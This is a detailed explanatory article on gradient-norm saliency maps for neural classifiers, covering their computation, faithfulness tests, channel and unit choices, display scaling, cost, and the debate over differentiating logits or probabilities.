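# Gradient-norm saliency maps: how they explain neural classifiers, how they mislead, and how they are tested

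## Gradients, classifiers and explanation maps

A gradient-norm saliency map is an explanation of a single decision by a neural classifier. It assigns each element of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, a number that measures how strongly a very small change in that element affects the classifier's score for a class. For a photograph, the numbers form a second picture of the same size, in which bright areas mark the pixels with the largest values. This map is also called a vanilla gradient, simple gradient or sensitivity map. "Saliency map" alone is a broader term for any picture or list that assigns an importance value to each element of a single input.

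People want explanation maps because a classifier outputs only a label with a probability, and this does not show which parts of the input mattered.

### From input to probability

A classifier takes its input as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 16 by 16 pixels becomes a vector of 256 brightness values, and a colour image has three values for each pixel. For text, the network first replaces each word or word fragment with a vector of learned numbers.

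The classifier is a function that turns this vector into one score for each class. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher logit counts in favour of its class. A further function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

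probability of class c = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

If the logits are 3 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat", their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

A network's layers turn the input into logits. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function, any stack of layers would reduce to one linear function.

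### The gradient at one input

The derivative of a function of one variable is the rate at which the function's value changes when the variable changes slightly. The gradient of a function of many variables is the vector of such rates, one for each variable with the others held fixed.

Suppose a score depends on two inputs, S = x₁² + x₁x₂. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the score is 3. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁ + x₂, which equals 4 at this point, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 1. The gradient is therefore (4, 1), and a gradient-norm map of this input would consist of the values 4 and 1.

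The gradient also yields a linear stand-in for the function near the chosen point, the first-order Taylor approximation:

S ≈ 3 + 4(x₁ − 1) + 1(x₂ − 2)

If both inputs rise by 0.1, the approximation gives 3.5 and the true score is 3.52. If both rise by 1, the approximation gives 8 and the true score is 10. The gradient also depends on the input values. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2 it is (2, 0), so a map made there would give the second input no importance.

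A linear model avoids these complications. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its gradient is the vector of weights, whatever the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start from this case in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arguing that the size of a weight in a linear model defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but its first-order Taylor approximation around a given image is a linear model whose weights are the gradient. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) stress in *Robust Explainability* that the parameters of a deep network no longer serve directly as importance values, and that the map is only a first-order approximation.

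### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing the gradient of a large network. It applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. At each operation, it multiplies the derivative arriving from the output side by the derivative of that operation.

*An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) works through the function (x + y) · z with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass computes the sum, 3, and then the product, −12. The backward pass starts at the output with a derivative of 1. At the multiplication, the derivative with respect to the sum is z, which is −4, and the derivative with respect to z is the sum, 3. The addition passes −4 unchanged to both x and y. A small increase in z therefore raises the result by three times as much, while a small increase in x or y lowers it by four times as much.

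A ReLU behaves like a switch in this calculation. Its derivative is 1 where its input was positive in the forward pass. Elsewhere it is 0 and the gradient along that route stops. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see the effect:

- first unit: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- second unit: h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- logit: 3h₁ + 5h₂

For the input (1, 1), the second unit receives −1 and outputs zero. Only the first unit passes gradient back, so the gradient of the logit is (3, 3). For the input (3, 1), both units are active, and the gradient is (3 + 5, 3 − 10), or (8, −7). The weights are the same in both cases, but the active units differ, so a map made for one image does not carry over to another.

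Backpropagation is mostly used for training. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and the training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A saliency map instead uses the derivative of one class's score with respect to the input, with the weights fixed at their trained values. In the small network above, at the input (1, 1), this derivative is the pair (3, 3). The derivative of the logit with respect to the weight 3 is h₁, which equals 2, and it measures the effect of adjusting the network rather than the input.

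Both kinds of derivative come from the same chain of operations. In *COMS 4995 Lecture 7*, from a course at Columbia University, Zemel introduces the method by pointing out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the input was already available, though training doesn't use it, and that it shows how sensitive the model is to changes in its input.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. These two qualities are easy to confuse when judging a saliency map. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog". If most of the dogs in the training photographs stood on grass, the logit for "dog" may depend mainly on the green texture. In that case, a faithful map would highlight the lawn and look wrong, while almost everyone would accept an unfaithful map that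 outlined the dog.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

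They also hold that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. The objection extends to answer keys written by people, because these record what the model should have used, and an explanation has to account for the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a saliency map is correct. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of a dog beside a book. VGG-16, a widely used image network, classified it as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map highlighted the dog, as expected, but also some areas around the book. The map may be wrong about those areas, or it may just as well be correctly showing something odd in the network. The chapter concludes that there is no ground truth to check the map against,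 and that a reader can at most reject explanations that obviously make no sense, and even then without much confidence.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists utility as a criterion alongside faithfulness and plausibility, and defines it as whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that would score well on utility but have no faithfulness at all. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight was random.

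How, then, can anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions, often unstated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that differ sharply between near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs then count against the method.
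- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

Heat maps depend on the last assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly do not endorse. It fails even for the two-input score used earlier, x₁² + x₁x₂. The effect of changing x₂ depends on the value of x₁, and a heat map cannot show this because it gives each element only one number.

An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect every method to fail a strict test eventually, and they see little value in another counterexample. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. This standard is reasonable for gradient maps too, but it doesn't specify how much faithfulness is enough for a given use.

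### The first explanation vectors

Researchers used gradients to explain individual decisions before the deep image networks now associated with the practice. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010) addressed a limitation of feature selection, which could rank the inputs that mattered across a whole data set but could not explain a single case. In the paper's toy example, points inside a triangle belong to one class and points outside it to the other. Both coordinates are equally important over the whole data set, but near two of the triangle's sides the decision depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

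For a classifier with two classes, they define the explanation vector of an input as the gradient, at that input, of the learned probability of the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the absolute value shows by how much. For several classes, they differentiate the probability that the input does not belong to its assigned class. A positive entry then means that a small increase in the feature makes the assigned class less likely.

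The definition suits any classifier whose probability varies smoothly with the input, although Baehrens and colleagues warned that the vector can shrink to zero where that probability peaks. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a smooth substitute, a Parzen window estimator, which derives class probabilities from the density of nearby data points with each label. In a test on handwritten twos and eights, the substitute disagreed with the original classifier on only 2% of the test images. With this substitute, two classifiers that agree on all labels receive exactly the same explanation, however differently they work inside. Under the first of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions, this would count in the method's favour, which is some reason to be cautious about the assumption.

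In the most substantial trial, Baehrens and colleagues trained a probabilistic classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 others. The classifier's input was the count of each of 142 molecular substructures in a compound. They ranked the substructures by average derivative. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and five known to counteract their effect came almost at the bottom, with a mean rank of 138.

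The vectors also showed an exception. Epoxides, a group of substructures that usually makes a molecule mutagenic, had derivatives just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them. Chemists had already established that steroids are immune to this effect. A single ranking for the whole data set would have hidden the exception.

These results are encouraging, but they test the classifier and the explanation together. The derivatives could match chemical knowledge only if the classifier had learned the chemistry and the derivatives reflected what it had learned. The tenth substructure, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Baehrens and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, because its training data contained too few compounds of that kind. They are probably right, but a comparison with textbook chemistry cannot by itself distinguish a gap in what the classifier learned from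 a fault in the explanation.

None of these inputs had more than 256 elements, and the explanation vectors kept the sign of each derivative. Simonyan and colleagues, who acknowledged the earlier work, applied the idea to a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They differentiated the logit instead of the probability and kept only the absolute value of each derivative.

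## How a gradient-norm map is computed and what it costs

A gradient-norm map needs a trained network, one input and a chosen class. For a colour photograph, the procedure has six steps:

1. Prepare the image as for training, which usually means resizing it and rescaling its pixel values.
2. Run the forward pass and keep the intermediate values, which the backward pass will need.
3. Choose a class. This is normally the one with the highest score, but the method works for any class.
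4. Run one backward pass from the score of that class to the input, with the weights fixed. This gives one derivative for every colour value of every pixel.
5. Take absolute values and reduce the three colour derivatives of each pixel to a single number.
6. Scale the numbers to a range that a screen can show and display them as a picture.

The score in step 4 is usually the logit, although some programs use the probability.

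Mistakes in step 1 are easy to miss. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, notes that ResNet-18, a common image network, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, normalised by the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel. He also warns that OpenCV, a popular image library, loads the channels in the order blue, green, red, while most other Python libraries use red, green, blue. A program that gets either detail wrong still produces a map, but it describes the network's response to a distorted picture.

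In step 4, the backward pass has to use the true derivative of every operation. A max-pooling layer, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the derivative goes back to the position that held this value and the other positions receive zero. Some related methods change the rule for ReLUs to get cleaner pictures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the ordinary gradient with two of them, the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation. If a derivative of −2 arrives at a ReLU whose input was positive, the ordinary gradient passes it on, while both alternatives replace it with zero. If a derivative of 3 arrives at a ReLU whose input was negative, the deconvolutional network passes it on, while the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation replace it with zero. Maps made with these altered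 rules are not gradient-norm maps, because the values that reach the input are no longer derivatives of the score.

The first published maps of this kind were also averaged. Simonyan and colleagues made ten sub-images of each test image by cropping and mirroring, as they did for classification, and averaged the ten maps. A map from a single pass over one image can therefore look rougher than the ones in their paper.

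### Reducing three colour values to one

Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. Two common alternatives are the L1 norm, which adds the absolute values, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. The choice can change which of two pixels looks more important. Suppose pixel A has the channel derivatives (3, −4, 0) and pixel B has (3, 3, 3):

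| Reduction | Pixel A | Pixel B | Brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 4 | 3 | A |
| L1 norm | 7 | 9 | B |
| L2 norm | 5 | about 5.2 | B |

None of these rules is wrong. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change very little to affect the score a lot, and there are several ways to measure how much a colour has changed:

- If the changes in the three channels may add up to at most 0.01, the most effective change puts all of it into the channel with the largest derivative. The score then moves by about 0.04 for pixel A and 0.03 for pixel B, which is the order given by the largest absolute value.
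- If each channel may change by up to 0.01, the score moves by up to 0.07 for A and 0.09 for B, in line with the L1 norm.
- If the limit of 0.01 applies to the straight-line distance between the old and the new colour, the figures are 0.05 and about 0.052, in line with the L2 norm.

With three channels, the L1 norm is between one and three times the largest absolute value, and the L2 norm is between one and about 1.73 times it. So if one pixel's largest absolute derivative is more than three times another's, it ranks higher under all three rules. Changing the rule usually preserves the overall pattern of bright and dark areas but may change the exact ranking, which matters when a test deletes the highest-ranked pixels.

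If a program averages the channels before taking the absolute value, derivatives with opposite signs cancel, so pixel A drops to about 0.33 while pixel B stays at 3. This version measures the effect of changing all three channels together, so it misses a pixel where the network responds to a shift from green to red. Wang and colleagues also mention earlier work that used squared gradients. Squaring preserves the ranking of individual magnitudes but increases the contrast, since a derivative twice as large becomes four times as bright.

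Some software, such as Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods for PyTorch, leaves the user to decide how to combine the colour channels. Captum computes the gradient and takes its absolute value by default, but does not combine the channels or normalise the result. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore gives 3,072 values instead of 1,024. Two papers can use the same Captum function and so print different maps of the same image, depending on how they process these values.

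Two other techniques have confusingly similar names. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) introduced NormGrad, a saliency method that combines the norms of gradients and of a layer's activations. GradNorm balances several losses during training and does not produce a map.

### The missing sign

Taking the absolute value hides whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score, so pixels with derivatives of 4 and −4 look the same on the map.

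Discarding the gradient's sign can be justified for photographs, because a network that recognises a ball may respond to the contrast between the ball and its background. Brightening the ball's pixels would strengthen the contrast for a white ball on a dark floor but weaken it for a dark ball on a white floor. The gradients would then have opposite signs even though the network uses the same feature in both pictures. This justification is weaker where a larger input value has a fixed meaning, as with the substructure counts in the mutagenicity trial by Baehrens and colleagues. Captum has a setting that keeps the sign.

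Without signs, a reader also cannot work out what happens when several elements change together. The small network in the previous section has the gradient (8, −7) at the input (3, 1). If both inputs rise by 0.1, the logit rises by only 0.1, because the second input lowers it by 0.7 while the first raises it by 0.8. The gradient-norm map contains 8 and 7, so someone who added the two effects would expect a rise of 1.5.

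### The effect of units

A derivative is a rate of change per unit of input, so its size depends on the unit. Suppose a model predicts a risk score from height in metres and weight in kilograms:

score = 2 × height + 0.05 × weight

The gradient is (2, 0.05), so height appears 40 times as important as weight. If the model takes height in centimetres instead of metres, its coefficient becomes 0.02, and weight appears 2.5 times as important as height, although every prediction is the same. In general, multiplying a feature's values by a constant, and adjusting the model to match, divides the derivative with respect to that feature by the same constant.

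One way to remove the dependence on units is to multiply each derivative by the standard deviation of its feature, which gives the approximate effect of a typical difference between cases. If the standard deviation is 0.1 metres for height and 15 kilograms for weight, the values become 0.2 and 0.75, whichever unit the model uses for height. The result depends on the group of people used to calculate the standard deviations, but that is easier to defend than an arbitrary choice of unit. Multiplying the derivative by the input value also cancels a change of scale, but this gives gradient × input, a different explanation.

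The choice of units affects photographs less because all their values use the same unit. Storing brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every derivative by 255, and the difference disappears when the program scales the map for display. A small effect can remain when the network uses normalised channels, as ResNet-18 does, because the derivative with respect to a normalised value equals the one with respect to the original value multiplied by that channel's standard deviation. The three standard deviations are similar for ordinary photographs, so the ranking of pixels rarely changes much. For satellite images that combine visible light with radar, or for tables of medical measurements, the units can determine the whole ranking.

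### Turning the numbers into a picture

The raw values have no natural brightness, so a program has to choose a scale. The simplest choice is to divide every value by the largest, but this works badly if a few values are extreme. For example, if a map contains the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 10, dividing by 10 leaves the first four at no more than 4% of full brightness, and the picture looks like a single white dot on black.

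Clipping avoids this by replacing every value above a ceiling, often a high percentile of the map's own values, with the ceiling before scaling. With a ceiling of 0.4, the five values become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. The weaker structure is now visible, but the picture no longer shows that the last value was 25 times the one before it. On a map of 224 by 224 pixels, clipping at the 99th percentile gives about 500 pixels the same full brightness.

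Both methods usually scale each map separately, so brightness can't be compared between maps. Two maps can look identical even if every derivative is a thousand times smaller for one image than for the other. A scaled map also has a brightest pixel even when the score hardly responds to any pixel. Adding a colour bar with the original values, or using a common scale for all the maps in a figure, would solve this problem with almost no extra work.

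Further processing can also change how viewers interpret a map. Blurring merges scattered dots into a region, and laying the map over the photograph lets viewers connect bright spots to an object's outline. These steps can make the map easier to read, but they can also make it seem more plausible without making it more faithful to the classifier.

### Using the map to locate objects

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps could be used to locate objects in photographs by entering the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, an image-recognition competition. The task required a program to name an object and draw a box around it. They had trained their network only on image labels, without any boxes.

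They did not simply draw a box around the brightest pixels, because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the head of a dog. Instead, they used the map to provide starting points for GraphCut, an algorithm that separates foreground from background by colour:

1. They treated pixels above the 95% quantile of the map, the brightest 5%, as samples of the object and modelled their colours.
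2. They treated pixels below the 30% quantile as samples of the background and modelled those colours too. The remaining 65% did not contribute to either colour model.
3. GraphCut assigned every pixel to the foreground or the background.
4. They kept the largest connected piece of foreground and drew a box around it.

They repeated this for each of the network's five most likely classes. An image counted as an error if none of the five answers was correct, and the method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry, which used boxes in training, failed on 29.9%. The team's entry from the year before, a fully supervised system without a deep network, failed on 50.0% of the same data set.

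This was a strong result for a method trained without bounding boxes. It shows that large derivatives often fall on or near the object. It doesn't show how much of the success came from the map, since GraphCut can recover a whole object from a few well-placed pixels if the object's colour differs from the background. The subject of a photograph is also often near the centre, and Simonyan and colleagues did not report how well GraphCut would do if its starting points were always placed there. Some of the errors came from the network's classification rather than the map. The network left the correct class out of its top five on 17.7% of the validation images, and a good box with the wrong label does not count as correct.

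The experiment also tests how well the map locates the object rather than how faithfully it shows what the network relies on. If a network relies on an object's surroundings, a faithful map would lead to a worse box.

### Cost compared with other methods

The main practical advantage of the gradient-norm map is that it takes little computation. A 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 values. Estimating each derivative by changing one value slightly and rerunning the network would take 150,529 forward passes, including one for the unchanged image. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass.

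The backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In a layer of weighted sums, the forward pass multiplies each weight by an input, and the backward pass multiplies it by a derivative. Training takes more arithmetic because it also computes derivatives with respect to the weights, which aren't needed for a saliency map.

Other common methods repeat these passes. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients at several steps along a path from a reference input. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the score changes. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists how the number of passes grows for each method. The examples below assume a 224 by 224 image, 50 noisy copies, 50 steps and a covering square of 16 by 16 pixels that moves without overlap:

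| Method | What sets the cost | Forward passes | Backward passes | Reference input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm map | nothing further | 1 | 1 | no |
| SmoothGrad | number of noisy copies | 50 | 50 | no |
| Integrated Gradients | number of steps | 50 | 50 | yes |
| Occlusion | number of positions | 197 | 0 | yes |

The figure for SmoothGrad follows from its definition. Captum's entry for its noise-adding tool includes an extra factor for the number of features, which would make sense if the tool were combined with occlusion but not with a gradient map. The figure for occlusion includes one pass for each of the square's 196 positions and one for the intact image. Moving the square by 8 pixels at a time instead of 16 would require 729 positions, and covering one pixel at a time would require 50,176.

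More recent methods can require far more computation. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that divide an image into 64 regions and search for the order of revealing them that best restores the prediction. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that helps most, used about 4,080 forward passes per image.

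Computing a gradient-norm map also takes more memory than only running the model forwards, because the backward pass needs stored values from every layer. Gu and colleagues measured peak memory on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA-CAM, an explanation method that requires a backward pass, used 27.1 GB, or 16.0 GB with memory-saving settings. Their own search method, which only runs the model forwards, used 7.2 GB. LLaVA-CAM differs from a gradient-norm map, but both require storing values for a backward pass.

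Computing a gradient-norm map also requires access to the model's weights and internal operations. Someone who can only send images to a company's server and receive scores cannot make one, but could still use occlusion. With access, making a map for an ordinary image classifier takes few computing resources. Maps for several classes can share one forward pass, with one extra backward pass for each additional map.

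### Its place in current software and research

The gradient-norm map is still a standard method in explanation software. Captum's documentation calls it "a baseline approach for computing input attribution", where "baseline" means a simple method to compare others with, not a reference input. Xplique, a library for TensorFlow models, documents its version under the title *Saliency Maps*. By default, it explains the model's output for the target class, but the user can supply another function of the model, the input and the target.

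The method is also still taught. Birchfield's lecture notes present it as the first of two tools for finding where in an image a prediction comes from. The example is a small network that distinguishes cats from cars. Birchfield says an AI model wrote most of the text from online course notes, so the choice of topics reflects common teaching practice more than his own recommendation.

In research, the plain gradient serves mainly as a comparison method. Gu and colleagues included it when they evaluated their searches on image classifiers, including ResNet-101 and versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. For two larger models that generate text about images, they used LLaVA-CAM and an optimisation-based method instead. The plain gradient is therefore still a normal comparison for classifiers, but not always for newer kinds of model.

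Researchers include the gradient in comparisons because it takes little compute, needs no reference input and has few settings, so its popularity is not evidence that the maps are faithful. Outperforming it is only weak evidence that a new method is good. The comparison is more informative when the paper also includes stronger competitors, as Gu and colleagues did.

It also helps to know exactly which version of the gradient a paper used, because the term "gradient saliency" alone doesn't determine whether pixel A or pixel B should be brighter. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that authors should report them along with the heat map. They organise the field around five choices, such as the reference input and the path along which a method collects gradients. The same argument applies to the channel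 reduction and the input units, though these are not among the five.

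## Logit or probability: which score is differentiated

A gradient-norm map also depends on which of the network's outputs is differentiated. Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the probability of a class, and Simonyan and colleagues differentiated its logit. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the logarithm of the probability. Sometimes the choice is accidental. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that PyTorch classifiers usually end at the logits, so people often apply a method to the logit even when its inventors meant the probability.

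### The gradient of a log-probability

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(c) = logit of c − log(sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

The gradient of the first term is the gradient of logit c. For the second term, the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its contents divided by the contents. Each class k therefore contributes the gradient of its own logit, multiplied by exp(logit of k) and divided by the sum of all the exponentials. This multiplier is the probability p(k), so

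gradient of log p(c) = gradient of logit c − sum of [p(k) × gradient of logit k] over all classes k

The probabilities add up to one, so the subtracted term is a weighted average of all the logit gradients, including that of class c.

The gradient of p(c) is the gradient of log p(c) multiplied by p(c). The factor p(c) is the same for every pixel, so it disappears when the program scales the map for display. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, tried both scores and rarely saw a noticeable difference. A difference can appear when a method averages gradients over several inputs, as SmoothGrad does, because p(c) varies between inputs. The probability gradient also shrinks when the network is very confident because it contains the target logit's gradient multiplied by p(c)(1 − p(c)), as Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues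 (2020) show in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*.

The logit gives a different map. Suppose a network has three classes and two input features:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| Derivative of the logit, feature 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Derivative of the logit, feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logit map for class 1 is (2, 1), so feature 1 looks twice as important as feature 2. The weighted average of the logit gradients is 0.721 × 2 + 0.265 × 2, or about 1.97, for feature 1 and 0.721 × 1, or about 0.72, for feature 2. Subtracting this average from the logit map leaves about (0.03, 0.28), which makes feature 2 look about ten times as important as feature 1.

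Small changes to the input confirm this. Raising feature 1 by 0.1 raises the logits of classes 1 and 2 by 0.2 each, but the probability of class 1 only rises from 0.721 to 0.723. Raising feature 2 by 0.1 raises the logit of class 1 by just 0.1, but its probability rises from 0.721 to 0.741.

### What each score measures

The logit gradient shows what raises a class's score, while the log-probability gradient shows what distinguishes that class from the others. If a network has classes for dogs and wolves, fur may raise both logits, so the logit map for "dog" would highlight fur. The log-probability map would give more weight to features that distinguish the two animals, such as a collar.

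Simonyan and colleagues justified using the logit for a different task, generating an image that represents a class as strongly as possible. A program can increase a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted the image to depend only on the class in question. They also tried the probability and found the results "not visually prominent". They then used the logit for saliency maps without a separate argument. Their reason does not apply as well to saliency maps, because evidence against the other classes is part of why a classifier chose one class over another.

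Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability because the usual training loss for an image is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The gradient of that one probability therefore captures the input's whole effect on the loss, while getting the same information from logits requires the gradients of all of them. Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose probability gradients tend to vanish. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the input.

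*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based methods locate objects better when they use logits rather than probabilities, and Wang and Wang reach the same conclusion. This is expected because similar classes share most of an object's features, and the probability gradient largely cancels shared features.

### The logit-shift argument

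Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to logit gradients. Their argument has five premises:

1. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax.
2. This number may differ from one input to another, so it can be any function g of the input.
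3. A network with g added to every logit therefore gives the same probabilities as the original for every input, and has the same loss.
4. Its logit gradients are different, because each now includes the gradient of g. With a suitable g, the logit gradient of a class can take any value.
5. An explanation of a classifier should depend only on how it discriminates between classes.

They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. In the three-class example, suppose g is zero at the present input and falls by 2 for each unit increase in feature 1. Adding g to every logit changes the logit gradients to (0, 1), (0, 0) and (−2, 0). The logit map for class 1 therefore changes from (2, 1) to (0, 1), while the log-probability map stays at about (0.03, 0.28).

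The first four premises are mathematics, so only the fifth can be disputed. It resembles the assumption, described by Jacovi and Goldberg, that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. One reason to reject it is that two networks with different logits do work differently inside. But g cancels before it reaches the probabilities, so a map that highlights pixels because of g highlights something with no effect on the decision. The argument therefore holds when the aim is to explain the decision, but not when it is to explain the logit itself.

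Probability gradients can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapidly oscillating function to the loss. With an amplitude of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000, this function changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the loss's derivative with respect to a pixel by 10. Unlike the logit shift, this requires changing the output slightly.

### Does training settle the logits?

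One reply is that people explain trained networks, not arbitrary ones, and training might have given their particular logits a meaning.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) applied the shift to VGG-19, an image network with publicly available weights. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. Grad-CAM maps made from logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps made from probabilities did not change. Anyone who can upload a model could do this, and users would see no difference in its predictions. Further training would not remove the added term, because the loss does not depend on it.

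This shows that tampering is possible, but not that ordinary training produces large shifts, and there is some reason to think it doesn't. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero across the classes, so when the final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum, plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the classes' weight vectors at its random starting value. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this sum towards zero. The average logit should therefore vary little between inputs, which leaves little room for an arbitrary g.

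So the reply is partly right, but the starting weights and the penalty fix the average, and neither reflects how the network distinguishes classes. Even with a steady average, the map also keeps features that a class shares with a few close rivals. Suppose the example had 1,000 classes, and only classes 1 and 2 responded to the two features. Subtracting the average logit gradient would change the map for class 1 from (2, 1) to (1.996, 0.999), and feature 1 would still rank first. Lerma and Lucas also suggest that two training runs could produce the same probabilities with very different logit gradients, though they do not report such a pair.

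Wang and Wang tested nine trained networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They changed each image slightly in the direction given by the signs of a gradient and measured the target's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy. Changes in probability matched changes in accuracy, but changes in the logit matched neither. Steps based on the probability gradient raised probability and accuracy the most. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, confirmed the pattern. They also corrected the equations for the image changes and learned from Wang and Wang that the limit on each change had been 0.003, three times the published figure.

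Part of this result follows from calculus, since small steps along the gradient of a quantity should increase that quantity. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the difference between logit and probability matters in ordinary, unaltered networks. However, it used only the signs of the derivatives, which a gradient-norm map discards, so it does not test whether the map's largest values mark the right pixels.

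### Why logit gradients often look meaningful

Logit gradients often trace recognisable objects, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. The exponential of a logit, divided by a suitable constant, can serve as the joint probability density of an image and its class. The logit gradient then shows how to make the image more typical of that class. On this view, adding g changes which images are likely under the implicit model, but not how the classifier tells the classes apart.

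They predicted that logit gradients would look better when this implicit model was closer to the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a training penalty called score matching, which brings the implicit model closer to the data. Another had a penalty with the opposite effect, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by increasing the logits and measured how often an independently trained classifier recognised the intended class:

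| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed a similar pattern. Maps from the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty looked clearer and were better at identifying pixels that could be replaced with little loss of accuracy. Maps from the network trained with the opposite penalty did worst. Maps from the first two networks also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels more accurately than its own maps did. A map can evidently do well on such a test by showing where the object is, even if it describes a different model.

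The results support the proposal but do not settle it. Score matching also penalises large gradients, so the maps may be clearer because the networks are smoother. The gradient penalty alone produced the most recognisable images, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. Their ordinary network also assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit model was poor in at least one respect. They leave open why ordinary training should produce a good implicit model. They advise avoiding logit gradients for interpretation or, failing that, using networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty.

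### Class-contrastive gradients

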